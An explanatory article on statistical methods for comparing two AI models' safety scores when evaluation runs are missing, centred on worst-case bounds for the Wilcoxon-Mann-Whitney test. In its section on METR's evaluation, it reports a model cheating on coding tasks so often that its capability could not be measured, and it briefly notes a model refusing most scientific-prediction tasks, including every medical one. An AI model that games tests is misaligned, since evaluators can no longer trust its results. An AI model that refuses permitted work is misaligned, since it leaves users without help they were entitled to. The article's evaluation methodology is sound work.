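# Comparing Two Models' Safety Scores When Some Runs Are Missing: Worst-Case Bounds for the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test

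## Missing runs and the rank comparison of two models

A safety evaluation tests an AI model on a set of items, such as harmful requests or simulated tasks that offer a chance to misbehave, and scores how harmfully the model acts. Higher scores here mean more harmful behaviour. A run is one attempt by one model at one item, and each run should yield one score. To compare two models, an evaluator gives both the same items and checks whether one model's scores tend to be higher than the other's.

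The scores usually come from a judge, a second language model that grades the run against a rubric. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, the judge receives the task, the rubric and the agent's output after the run, and returns a number from 0 to 1 for how fully the agent carried out the request (*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, 2026). Other scales are coarser. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) grades answers to medical questions from 0 to 4 for the harm done by leaving out what the user needs. The coarsest scale assigns 1 to a violation, meaning a run that fails a pass/fail safety test, and 0 to a safe run.

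Some planned runs end without a score, and how those runs are treated can decide the comparison. Gringras gave each model the same clinical cases in two wordings, a patient's question and a doctor's consultation, and subtracted the doctor's harm score from the patient's. Eighteen of GPT-5.2's 125 graded answers were empty, nearly all of them answers to doctors. Scoring the empty answers as the worst possible gave a difference of −0.52, so the model looked worse for doctors. Leaving them out gave +0.41, so it looked worse for patients. The same reversal can happen when comparing two models instead of two wordings.

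### How a score goes missing

A missing run is any planned run without a known score, whatever the reason. The usual reasons are:

- The machinery crashes. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, lists API errors, network interruptions, dead containers and bugs in the scoring code.
- The run hits a time limit. An example in UK AISI's *Setting Limits* allows each item ten minutes of working time, with thirty minutes on the clock as a backstop.
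- A length limit truncates the output. Across the main run of IatroBench, GPT-5.2 returned 86 empty answers, and 85 of them had used up the full allowance of 2,048 tokens (word fragments).
- The model refuses, or a filter in front of it does. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a benchmark of scientific prediction tasks, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 refused 56% of the 100 public tasks, including every one in medicine.
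- The judge refuses, or its verdict is unreadable. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, log these two failures separately, because they are different facts about a judge.
- The evaluator disqualifies the run, because the model cheated or the test itself went wrong. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) excludes runs that errors by the simulated user spoiled.
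- Someone withholds the result. A developer may know the score of a run and not publish it.

A run in which the tested model refuses often still has a score, because in most tests of harmful behaviour refusing is the safe answer and earns a 0. The run is missing only if the score was meant to measure something the refusal doesn't reveal, or if a provider's filter blocks the request before the model can respond.

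Disqualified runs can affect a score as much as empty ones. The evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11.3 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours when they counted as successes. R&D World reported that discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

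A reader who sees only an average score can't tell how many runs were planned or how missing runs were handled. Inspect's own worked example has four items: one correct answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict. The software reports an accuracy of 0.5, calculated from the first two alone. *SpatialBench* (2025) flags crashed runs as missing but counts them as failures. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) drops runs ended by a provider error but scores zero for runs the model itself failed to finish.

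### Rubin's three kinds of missingness

How much missing runs distort the comparison depends on why they are missing. In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin proposed treating which values are missing as random, and asking how the probability that a value is missing depends on the values. *On two-sample testing for data with arbitrarily missing values* (Zeng, Adams and Bodenham, 2024) describes the classification that grew out of this idea.

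Scores are *missing completely at random* if the chance that a score is missing does not depend on any score, observed or unobserved. A network outage that stops whichever runs are in progress comes close to this. The completed runs are then a random sample of the planned ones, so leaving out the rest makes the comparison less precise but does not bias it.

Scores are *missing at random* if the chance of a gap may depend on things the evaluator has observed but, given those, does not depend on the missing score. Despite the name, the gaps can follow a strong pattern. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of an AI dental hygiene coach, missing scores clustered in particular judges and metrics and, for one judge, in longer prompts. The evaluator knows all three for every run. If harmful and harmless answers to prompts of equal length are equally likely to lose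 their scores, those scores are missing at random. The evaluator can't confirm this condition from the completed scores, because checking it would require the missing ones.

Scores are *missing not at random* (also called informative missingness) if the chance that a score is missing depends on what it would have been, even after accounting for everything observed. For example, suppose two models each commit 20 violations in 100 runs, and the judge refuses to grade the most dangerous text, which includes half of model A's violations and nothing from model B. The graded runs show 10 violations in 90 for A, or 11%, against 20% for B, although the models' true violation rates are equal.

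Real cases are harder to classify. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) stops an agent after five hours and scores whatever files exist by then. The stopped runs averaged 20.7 points out of 100, against 33.2 for the others. Harder tasks ran out of time more often, which an evaluator could allow for, but the stopped runs also scored lower within each of the three difficulty tiers. Discarding them would remove mostly poor runs. However, stopping the runs may have caused some of the shortfall, and nobody knows what those agents would have scored with more time.

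### The Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test on complete data

Suppose for now that every score is known, with n runs of model A and m of model B. The Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney (WMW) test uses only the order of the scores to assess whether the two sets could have come from the same distribution.

If three runs of A score 7, 4 and 2 on a ten-point harm scale, and three runs of B score 4, 1 and 0, the test ranks all six scores from least to most harmful. The two 4s share places four and five, so each gets the average rank of 4.5, called a midrank.

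| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | B | B | A | A | B | A |
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6 |

A's ranks add up to 13.5. The smallest possible sum for three runs is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The test statistic W is the amount by which A's sum exceeds this minimum, so W = 13.5 − 6 = 7.5. In general, W = R − n(n + 1)/2, where R is the sum of A's ranks and n is the number of A's runs.

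W also counts the pairs, out of the nine that match a run of A with a run of B, in which A's run scores higher, with a tie counting one half. A's run that scored 7 is higher than all three of B's runs, the run that scored 4 is higher than two and ties with one, and the run that scored 2 is higher than two. The total is again 3 + 2.5 + 2 = 7.5. Dividing by the number of pairs gives W/nm = 0.83, which estimates the chance that a randomly chosen run of A is more harmful than a randomly chosen run of B, with ties again counting half.

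If both models drew their scores from one distribution, each would be equally likely to score higher in any pair, and W would average nm/2, here 4.5. Without ties, its variance would be nm(n + m + 1)/12, here 5.25. Ties reduce the variance by nm/(12(n + m)(n + m − 1)) times the sum of d³ − d over all distinct scores, where d is the number of runs that share a given score. Here the reduction brings the variance to 5.10.

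The p-value is the chance, if the two distributions are the same, of a W at least as far from nm/2 as the observed one, in either direction. In large samples W is close to normally distributed, so the evaluator divides W − nm/2 by the square root of the variance to get z, and reads the p-value off the normal curve. Zeng and colleagues mention 50 runs per sample as one working rule for "large". With only six runs in total, counting the possible rankings is safer. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six ranks belong to A, and 6 of them put W at least as far from 4.5 as 7.5 is, so p = 6/20 = 0.30. The normal curve gives 0.18. Even if all three of A's runs rank above all of B's, the p-value is 0.10, so a comparison with three runs per model can never reach the customary threshold of 0.05.

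That threshold sets the rate of Type I errors, which are declarations of a difference when there is none. With a sound test at the 0.05 level, that rate is about 5%. Power is the chance of declaring a difference that exists, and it grows with the number of runs. In a simulation by Zeng and colleagues, with complete samples from two normal distributions half a standard deviation apart, the WMW test detected the difference 30% of the time with 20 values per sample, 68% with 50 and 93% with 100. Missing runs can raise the Type I error rate and reduce power. The judge that skips A's worst answers makes equal models look different, while a method cautious enough to rule out that error will miss some real differences.

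Ranks suit harm scores because the distances between points on most harm scales have no fixed meaning. *MME-Safety* (2026) grades the intent behind its test prompts from 0 to 10, where 1 to 3 stands for minor, reversible harm, 4 to 6 for irreversible harm short of death, and 7 to 10 for lethal or catastrophic harm. An average gives the step from 3 to 4, which crosses from reversible to irreversible harm, the same weight as the step from 4 to 5, which doesn't. Renumbering the scale can also change which model has the higher average. If one model's two runs score 4 and 4 and the other's score 1 and 6, the averages are 4 and 3.5. If the rubric used 10 in place of 6, the second average would be 5.5 and the order of the models would flip, even though the runs were the same. W is 2 out of 4 pairs under both numberings.

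Researchers differ in how they compare models' safety scores. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, chose the Mann-Whitney test (another name for the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test) to compare language models on a harm scale from 1 to 5, partly because such a scale gives only an order. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) averages human safety ratings from 0 to 3 and compares models with Welch's t-test, a test of means. Many evaluations run no test. Of 40 papers on language-model safety that Machado and colleagues examined, only 10% used statistical methods to analyse attack success rates in more depth.

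### Two models with fifteen missing runs

In the running example, an evaluator plans 100 pass/fail runs for each of two models, so n = m = 100. Model A completes n' = 95 runs, with 30 violations. Model B completes m' = 90, with 10 violations. The scores of the other five runs of A and ten of B are unknown. The violation rates among completed runs are 31.6% for A and 11.1% for B, and the evaluator wants to know whether A is less safe than B.

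If all fifteen missing runs had been safe, A would have 30 violations in 100 runs and B would have 10. Of the 10,000 pairs of runs, A's run would be more harmful in 2,700 and B's in 700, with ties in the other 6,600. Counting each tie as half gives W = 2,700 + 3,300 = 6,000, compared with an expected 5,000 if the models were alike, and W/nm = 0.60. The ties reduce the variance from 167,500 to about 80,400, so z is about 3.5 and the p-value is about 0.0004. These figures assume that all the missing runs were safe, but some may have been violations.

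Partial identification means reporting the range of answers that the data and the stated assumptions allow, instead of one number. The economist Charles Manski did much to develop it from the late 1980s on. With no assumption about the missing runs, A's violation rate over its 100 planned runs lies between 30% and 35%, and B's between 10% and 20%. A's rate therefore exceeds B's by 10 to 25 percentage points. Unlike a confidence interval, this range reflects only the missing runs and leaves out the uncertainty from having sampled only 100 runs. A larger evaluation would not narrow it if the same share of runs went missing.

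A range of possible results can be enough to decide one claim but not another. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, apply this idea to AI evaluations, but they vary the scoring rule rather than the missing scores. They used five scoring rules to compute attack success rates from the same outcomes on AgentDojo, a security benchmark for AI agents. Claude 3.5 had the lowest rate under all five. Gemini 2.0 had a lower rate than GPT-4o-mini under three rules and a higher one under the other two, so the results are enough to identify the safest model but not to rank the other two.

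In the running example, A's violation rate is higher than B's however the missing runs would have turned out. Determining whether the difference is too large to attribute to chance requires the range of W and its p-value over every possible set of missing scores. Zeng and colleagues derived these bounds and applied them to a clinical trial of a kidney drug, but no published AI safety evaluation appears to have used them.

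## Dropping missing runs, imputing them, or giving them a fixed score

Most evaluators drop the missing runs, impute scores for them (fill in plausible values), or give them all the same fixed score. These methods are simpler than computing bounds over every possible missing score, and they let evaluators use an ordinary test. But the reliability of the test's p-value depends on the assumption behind the chosen method.

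### Dropping the missing runs

Dropping missing runs, also called complete-case analysis, means analysing only the completed runs. If scores are missing completely at random, the WMW test on the completed runs is an ordinary test with fewer runs. Its Type I error rate stays at 5%, and it only loses some power. For two normal distributions half a standard deviation apart, losing 10 of 100 runs per model lowers the power from about 93% to about 90%. Zeng and colleagues accept that dropping is the more powerful choice when the loss is known to be random.

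Two models usually attempt the same items, so when B's run on an item crashes, the evaluator must decide whether to keep A's run on that item. Dobler, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Quasi-randomization-based inference for multivariate Mann-Whitney effects under random missingness*, give a reason to keep it. They study subjects who are each measured several times; in an evaluation, the items would be the subjects. Their method uses every observed value, including those from subjects with missing values. They prove that if values are missing completely at random, their estimates of how often one measurement exceeds another are unbiased in large samples. Their tests also allow for correlation between values from the same subject, which the ordinary WMW test ignores.

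Dropping missing runs can keep the test's false positive rate at 5% even when missingness is informative, provided both models lose the same kinds of runs at the same rates. Suppose a judge refuses to grade half of all violations, whichever model committed them. If the two models were equally harmful, their completed runs would still have the same score distribution, so the test would be no more likely than usual to find a difference. If the true violation rates were 30% and 10%, the rates among completed runs would be 17.6% and 5.3%, which are both too low but still in the right order.

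Dropping missing runs biases the comparison when the models lose different kinds of runs. Take the earlier case of two models with equal violation rates of 20%, where the judge skips half of A's violations and none of B's. With 100 runs per model, the test on the graded runs gives a p-value of about 0.09. With 1,000 runs per model and the same pattern of loss, the p-value is about one in ten million, and the evaluator wrongly concludes that A is safer. Adding runs reduces the random error but not the bias. *Two-Sample Testing with Missing Data via Energy Distance* (Aleksić and Milošević, 2025) cites simulations of another two-sample test in which the Type I error rate of complete-case analysis approaches 100% as the samples grow.

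### Imputing or modelling the missing scores

The argument for imputation is that an evaluator usually knows something about a missing run, such as the item, the length of the prompt, and how other models did on that item. Dropping the run discards this information.

For example, a model attempts 50 short prompts and 50 long ones. All the short prompts yield scores, with 5 violations, but only 25 of the long prompts yield scores, with 10 violations. Dropping the unscored runs gives 15 violations in 75 runs, or 20%. If the unscored long prompts had the same 40% violation rate as the scored ones, the rate over all 100 runs would be 25%. Dropping runs underestimates the rate here because long prompts are more likely to lead to violations and more likely to lose their scores.

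A *doubly robust estimator* makes this kind of correction with some protection against mistakes. Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, apply one to human ratings of AI answers, many of which are missing because users don't bother to give them. (The first author is not the Zeng of the rank test.) The method needs two predictions for each run, both based on what the evaluator knows about it: the score, μ, and the chance that the score is available, π. The estimated average score is the average over all planned runs of

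μ + R(Y − μ)/π,

where Y is the actual score and R is 1 if that score is known and 0 if it is missing. In large samples the estimate is correct if either prediction is correct, even if the other is wrong.

The example with long and short prompts shows why. Suppose the evaluator wrongly predicts a violation rate of 20% for every prompt, but correctly puts the chance of getting a score at 100% for short prompts and 50% for long ones. The short prompts were all scored, so they contribute their 5 actual violations. For the long prompts, the predictions add up to 10 violations. The 25 scored long-prompt runs had 10 violations, 5 more than predicted, and dividing that surplus by 0.5 adds another 10. The total is 25 violations in 100 runs, which is correct. Now suppose the evaluator correctly predicts violation rates of 10% and 40%, but wrongly puts the chance of a score at 75% for every prompt.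 The predictions add up to 25 violations and there is no surplus to divide, so the wrong value of π doesn't change the estimate.

Item-response models, which come from educational testing, use many test-takers' results together to estimate the properties of each item. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) gives each AI model an ability θ, and each item an easiness b and a discrimination a (how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones). Up to a scaling constant, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(aθ + b)). The method estimates these numbers from the available results and skips the missing ones. In the paper's simulations, it stayed accurate under various patterns and rates of missing results.

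Qu and colleagues estimated ability from correct answers, but a safety evaluator could instead estimate a tendency to do harm from violations. If A's missing runs were on items where nearly every other model commits a violation, the fitted statistical model would predict violations for A as well. Fitting it requires results from many models. Qu and colleagues had up to 2,211, and an evaluator with only two would have little data for the fit.

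*Multiple imputation* accounts for the fact that a filled-in score is a guess. The analyst fills each gap several times with random draws from a prediction, analyses each completed dataset, and combines the results. With M datasets, the variance of the combined estimate is the average variance within the datasets plus (1 + 1/M) times the variance between them, so the more the guesses vary, the wider the final interval. *Protocol of the digital long COVID study* describes plans to use multiple imputation in a trial that also uses Mann-Whitney tests. The main analysis assumes that values are missing at random, and further analyses are planned to see how much departures from that assumption would matter.

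These methods normally depend on that assumption. Zeng, Arbour and colleagues require that what the analyst knows about the users and the questions fully explains which ratings are missing. If a judge skips answers because they are dangerous, prompt length only partly explains which answers go unscored. In the example above, the 25 unscored long prompts could all have produced safe runs or all produced violations, so the true violation rate could be anything from 15% to 40%. The estimate of 25% is only as believable as the claim that scored and unscored long prompts are alike.

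Aleksić and Milošević find that certain imputation methods often beat complete-case analysis, even when data are missing completely at random, if the analyst calculates the p-value with a resampling procedure suited to imputed data. But they study subjects with several measurements each, where the remaining measurements help predict the missing one. A run meant to produce a single score has no other measurements, so any gain from imputation must come from knowledge of the item or of other models.

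### Giving every missing run the same score

A fixed score needs no statistical model, and anyone can check it. Counting incomplete runs as failures also removes the reward for not finishing. If an evaluator drops those runs instead, a model that crashes on the hardest items ends up with a better average than one that attempts them and fails.

Clinical trials have a version of this for rank tests, called *worst-rank scoring*, which ranks patients with missing outcomes below every patient with a known outcome. The statistician John Lachin formalised it in 1999, and Zeng and colleagues cite two heart-failure trials that used it. The method makes most sense when the reason an outcome is missing is itself a bad outcome. *Effect of a combined brief narrative exposure therapy with case management*, the protocol of a trial for people with traumatic stress after intensive care, specifies the same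 worst rank for all patients with missing symptom scores in a modified WMW test, because the investigators expect death to be the main reason for missing scores. Their null hypothesis is that the two groups have the same distributions of symptom changes and of deaths, so a significant result would show a difference in at least one of the two, without showing which.

In an AI evaluation, worst-rank scoring likewise combines whether a model does more harm with whether it fails to finish more often. Some buyers would want the combined result, but it can mislead as a measure of harm alone. Suppose models A and B each have a violation rate of 20%, and random crashes stop 20 of A's 100 runs and none of B's. About 16 of A's 80 completed runs will be violations. Counting the crashes as violations gives A a rate of about 36% and B 20%, with a p-value of about 0.01, although the models are equally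 harmful.

The right fixed score also depends on what the scale measures. A score of 0 is a failure on a capability test but the best possible result on a harm scale. If an evaluator follows the capability convention and scores missing runs as 0 on a harm test, a model that crashes on every item gets a perfect safety score. To remove this reward for not finishing, the evaluator has to score missing runs at the harmful end of the scale, but in Gringras's test of medical advice, doing so reversed the sign of the comparison.

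### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the choice can matter. It tested capability, so higher results mean a more capable model. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested in the same setup. It calculated the model's 50% time horizon (the task length the model completes half the time) three times, each time treating the attempts where it cheated differently.

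| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, a fixed score chosen so that models don't benefit from cheating. This gives the narrowest interval, but it assumes that the model would have failed all of those tasks if it hadn't cheated. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating avoids this assumption, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a model with a long horizon. The upper end of the resulting interval is almost 900 times the lower end. Counting the attempts as successes gives a figure far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

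The choice also affects how the model ranks against others. Transformer reports that at 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 71 or over 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

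### What evaluation software does by default

Evaluators sometimes choose a treatment unintentionally because their software has one built in. Inspect's defaults depend on the kind of failure. By default, the first error in any run stops the whole evaluation, according to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*. This is the strictest setting, and an evaluator with an unreliable connection to a model may well relax it, for instance by allowing errors in up to 10% of runs. Inspect then displays a warning, leaves the failed runs unscored, and averages only the completed runs.

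In the running example, this setting would amount to dropping the missing runs. If all fifteen had crashed, A would have errors in 5% of its runs and B in exactly 10%. Neither exceeds the limit, so the software would finish both evaluations and report violation rates of 31.6% for A and 11.1% for B.

Another option is to score a crashed run on what the model did before the crash. UK AISI intends this for evaluations in which a crash is a meaningful result, usually a failure. In a harm test, however, it can make a crashed run count as safe, because the run may have ended before the harmful step. If none of the fifteen missing runs had reached that step, the rates would be 30% and 10%, the same as if every missing run had been safe.

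Inspect treats other gaps in other ways:

- Refusals and empty answers score 0 by default when the scorer labels them as giving no answer, and they stay in the average.
- If a provider's content filter stops the model, Inspect scores what the model has produced so far. The evaluator can choose to count such refusals as errors instead, and UK AISI explains how to do this for the tested model while still letting the judge refuse.
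- Runs that hit a time, message or token limit also get a score, which UK AISI's *Errors and Limits* describes as nearly always "incorrect".
- Inspect leaves a judge's unreadable verdict out of the average and doesn't ask the judge again.

A single evaluation can therefore drop some missing runs and give others a fixed score. If A mostly returns empty answers and B mostly triggers unreadable verdicts, the software treats their missing runs differently, even though the evaluator set both models up the same way.

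When each item gets several attempts, Inspect averages them before counting unscored items, which can hide missing scores completely. UK AISI gives the example of an item with one correct attempt and one that the judge couldn't score. The item counts as fully correct and the summary shows no unscored items, although the log still contains the individual attempts.

Other tools handle missing scores differently. Databricks, a data platform, shows a message with the number of rows that had judge errors, according to Microsoft's documentation. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, offers a setting that leaves failed runs out of the log so that the evaluator can find and retry them. An evaluation tool for the website software Drupal drops questions with judge errors but fails the whole evaluation if it could score fewer than half. This prevents a pass based on a few questions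 that happened to score well. But an evaluation with scores for only 51 of 100 questions can still pass, and the missing 49 could easily change the result.

### Error rates in simulation

Zeng and colleagues measured how often the WMW test falsely detects a difference under these treatments. They drew two samples of 100 scores from the same normal distribution, removed up to 40% of each, and ran the test at the 0.05 level, repeating this 5,000 times. They compared dropping the missing scores with two simple kinds of imputation. *Mean imputation* replaces each missing score with the average of the observed ones, and *hot-deck imputation* replaces it with a randomly chosen observed score.

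When scores were missing completely at random, dropping the missing runs kept the Type I error rate at 5%, while both kinds of imputation raised it above 5%. A rough calculation shows why mean imputation does this. Suppose two equally harmful models each lose 20 of 100 scores, and A's remaining scores average slightly higher than B's. Mean imputation then makes all 20 of A's filled-in scores higher than all 20 of B's, so A scores higher in all 400 pairs between them, when about 200 would be expected. The extra 200 pairs shift W by about half its standard deviation of 409, however small the difference between the averages.

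Hot-deck imputation fails because the test counts the copied scores as independent, although they add no information. If 20 of each model's 100 scores are copies of its own completed scores, the variance of W is about 45% larger than the test assumes. A large-sample calculation shows that the evaluator would find a false difference about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate.

In a second simulation, only scores above zero could go missing, and dropping missing runs exceeded 5% as well. Both samples had the same rule, but it removed about the same share of each sample however many scores above zero the sample contained. Suppose one sample of 100 has 55 scores above zero and the other has 45. If each loses 20 of them, 35 of the remaining 80 scores are above zero in one sample and 25 of 80 in the other. The gap grows from 10 percentage points to 12.5, so chance differences look larger than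 they are. Dropping would have kept to 5% if each score above zero had had the same fixed chance of going missing in both samples.

A larger problem arises if only one model loses its high scores. Zeng and colleagues also simulated samples of small whole-number scores in which one sample lost scores at random and the other lost only scores above zero. When 20% of each sample is missing in this way, a large-sample calculation suggests that a test that drops the missing scores finds a false difference about one time in five. The worst-case test kept its Type I error rate under 5% in all these simulations, but in those with normal distributions it lost much of its power once more than 10% of the scores were missing.

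The researchers didn't test multiple imputation, item-response models or doubly robust estimators. Their results are evidence against filling in each missing score once and treating the guess as data. Multiple imputation exists largely to correct that mistake, and with a good prediction model it could plausibly control the error rate when scores are missing at random. If the chance that a score is missing depends on the score itself, multiple imputation would also need a correct description of that dependence, which can't be determined from the completed runs.

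### The running example under each treatment

In the running example, dropping the fifteen missing runs leads to the same conclusion at the 0.05 level as giving them either fixed score.

| Treatment of the missing runs | A's violation rate | B's violation rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 31.6% | 11.1% | 0.0007 |
| All counted as safe | 30% | 10% | 0.0004 |
| All counted as violations | 35% | 20% | 0.02 |

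Hot-deck imputation would on average give the same rates as dropping. If the evaluator uses worst-rank scoring and treats a missing run as worse than a violation, as the trial of traumatic stress treats death as worse than any symptom score, the missing runs form a third category above the violations. B has twice as many missing runs as A, so the gap between the models narrows. W falls from 5,750, its value when all missing runs count as violations, to 5,625, and the p-value rises to 0.051, which takes it over the significance threshold.

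Some trial analysts guard against such choices by trying several imputations and accepting a result if all of them agree. Zeng and colleagues cite the original analysis of the kidney-drug trial as an example. The three treatments in the table would pass this check, since every p-value is below 0.05. But none of them is the worst case for the claim that A is less safe, because each treats both models' missing runs alike. Counting all missing runs as violations raises B's rate by 10 percentage points but also raises A's by 5, so the gap narrows by only 5 points. The gap is smallest if A's five missing runs were safe and B's ten were violations, which gives rates of 30% and 20% and a p-value of about 0.10.

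## Bounding the rank test over every possible missing score

An evaluator could declare a difference between two models only if no possible set of missing scores would remove it. This standard is stricter than requiring several treatments of the missing runs to agree. Zeng and colleagues extended the WMW test to meet it, and their version doesn't require the evaluator to predict the missing scores or explain why they are missing.

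W depends only on the order of the scores, and its lowest and highest possible values can be calculated directly from the completed runs. This avoids having to check every possible set of missing scores. Fifteen missing pass/fail runs allow 32,768 sets, and a continuous scale allows infinitely many. The calculation is simplest when no two scores are equal and a missing score could always be lower or higher than every known one. Coarse scales and scales with end points need some adjustments.

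### Counting the unknown pairs

With n planned runs of model A and m of model B, there are nm pairs that match a run of A with a run of B. If n' and m' of these runs have a score, the evaluator knows which model scored higher in n'm' of the pairs. Let W' be the number of known pairs in which A's run scores higher, which is the ordinary WMW statistic for the completed runs. Each of the other nm − n'm' pairs contains at least one missing run and adds either 0 or 1 to W. Therefore

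W' ≤ W ≤ W' + (nm − n'm').

This is the central theorem of Zeng and colleagues' method. W equals the lower bound if every missing run of A would have scored below all of B's runs and every missing run of B would have scored above all of A's, because A then has the lower score in every unknown pair. W equals the upper bound if A's missing runs would have scored above all of B's runs and B's missing runs below all of A's. Since the missing scores could produce either bound, the evaluator can't narrow the range without making an assumption about them. W can also equal any whole number between the bounds, because moving one missing score past one score of the other model changes W by 1.

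The documentation of *wmwm*, an R package that carries out the test, has a small example. Model A has five planned runs. Four have scores of 3.5, 6.2, 7.6 and 9.2, and the fifth score is missing. Model B has four runs, with scores of −1.7, −0.5, 0.2 and 1.3. All of A's known scores are higher than all of B's, so W' = 4 × 4 = 16. The missing run forms four more pairs with B's runs, so W is between 16 and 20.

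Zeng and colleagues prove the theorem using ranks instead of pairs. In the small example, A's four known scores have ranks 5 to 8 out of eight, which add up to 26. Subtracting the smallest possible sum for four runs, 10, gives 16. If A's missing score is the lowest, it takes rank 1 and moves A's other runs up to ranks 6 to 9. A's rank sum is now 31, but the smallest possible sum for five runs is 15, so W is still 16. Adding a run of A at the bottom always raises A's rank sum and the smallest possible sum by the same amount, and adding a run of B at the top doesn't change A's ranks, so the lower bound is W'. If A's missing score is the highest, it takes rank 9, A's rank sum is 35 and W is 20.

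### The decision rule

As with complete data, the test measures how far W is from nm/2 in standard deviations, σ = √(nm(n + m + 1)/12). These formulas use the planned numbers of runs, because W is the statistic the evaluator would have had with no runs missing. In a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, the evaluator declares

- A more harmful if W' > nm/2 + 1.96σ;
- B more harmful if W' + (nm − n'm') < nm/2 − 1.96σ;
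- no difference otherwise.

Both ends of the range must be significant and on the same side of nm/2. Small p-values at both ends are not enough. If an evaluator plans 100 runs per model and every run crashes, W could be anything from 0 to 10,000. Each end is about 12 standard deviations from nm/2 = 5,000, so both p-values are close to zero, and an evaluator who looked only at those would declare a difference without any data. But A is the more harmful model at one end and B is at the other, and some sets of missing scores in between would give W = 5,000 and a p-value of 1.

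An evaluator who wants to know only whether A is more harmful can use a one-sided test and declare A more harmful if W' > nm/2 + 1.645σ, regardless of the upper end of the range. The one-sided p-value falls steadily as W rises, so it is always largest at the lower end, and the problem with opposite sides doesn't arise. The evaluator has to choose the direction before seeing any scores, because choosing it afterwards would double the Type I error rate.

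Zeng and colleagues used one-sided tests in their reanalysis of the kidney-drug trial because they were testing whether the drug lowered a marker of kidney damage. When they dropped patients with missing measurements, four of the seven doses had a significant effect. Allowing for every possible missing measurement raised the p-value for the 7.5 mg dose from 0.002 to 0.11. Only the 20 mg dose remained significant after a correction for testing seven doses.

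### Continuous scores with fifteen missing runs

Suppose the two models in the running example receive a continuous harm score instead of a pass or fail. As before, the evaluator plans 100 runs of each, and A completes 95 and B completes 90. The evaluator knows the order of 95 × 90 = 8,550 pairs and doesn't know the order of the other 1,450:

- 450 pairs match a missing run of A with a completed run of B;
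- 950 match a completed run of A with a missing run of B;
- 50 match two missing runs.

With nm/2 = 5,000 and σ of about 409, the upper threshold is about 5,802. The evaluator can therefore declare A more harmful only if A scores higher in at least 5,803 of the known pairs, or about 68% of them. That result holds even if A's five missing runs would have been less harmful than all of B's runs and B's ten missing runs more harmful than all of A's. Likewise, the evaluator can declare B more harmful only if B scores higher in at least 5,803 known pairs.

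If the evaluator dropped the missing runs, A would need to score higher in only 4,989 of the known pairs, or 58%. For normally distributed scores with equal spread, 58% corresponds to a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations between the models' averages in the completed runs. The 68% required by the worst-case test corresponds to about 0.66, more than twice as large. The one-sided worst-case test is only a little easier to pass, requiring 5,674 pairs, or 66%.

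### Reporting a range of p-values

A single verdict doesn't show how much the missing runs matter, so Zeng and colleagues suggest that an analyst without a significant result could report both the smallest and the largest possible p-values. These are the p-values at the two ends of the range of W if both ends are on the same side of nm/2. If the ends are on opposite sides, the largest p-value is 1 or very close to it. The table gives four possible results for the continuous example.

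| Known pairs in which A scores higher | Range of W | Range of p-values | p-value if missing runs are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 (70%) | 6,000 to 7,450 | below 0.0001 to 0.015 | below 0.0001 |
| 5,500 (64%) | 5,500 to 6,950 | below 0.0001 to 0.22 | 0.0008 |
| 4,600 (54%) | 4,600 to 6,050 | 0.010 to 1 | 0.37 |
| 4,275 (50%) | 4,275 to 5,725 | 0.076 to 1 | 1 |

With 6,000 pairs, every possible p-value is below 0.05, and the evaluator declares A more harmful. With 5,500 or 4,600, the result is significant at only one end of the range, so significance depends on the missing scores. With 5,500 pairs, W is above 5,000 throughout the range, so A would score higher in more than half of all pairs whatever the missing scores were, but the evaluator can't tell whether the difference is too large to attribute to chance. With 4,600 pairs, even the direction of the difference is uncertain. With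 4,275, no set of missing scores could have produced a significant difference. This last result is rare in the example because it requires A to score higher in 49.1% to 50.9% of the known pairs.

Researchers differ on how to report a result that is significant at only one end of the range of possible p-values. Zeng and colleagues do not reject the hypothesis that the distributions are the same, but say the analyst may note that the data are inconclusive. Perolat, Couso and colleagues (2015), in *Generalizing the Wilcoxon rank-sum test for interval data*, give such a result a separate verdict of "no decision". Their test rejects the hypothesis only if all possible p-values are below the threshold, and accepts it only if all are above.

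A separate verdict seems better suited to safety evaluations. If an evaluator reports only "no significant difference", readers may conclude that the two models are about equally safe. A p-value range from below 0.0001 to 0.22 shows that the missing runs prevent a conclusion and that recovering them might allow one. Even a range entirely above 0.05 doesn't show that the models are equally harmful, since a larger evaluation could still find a difference.

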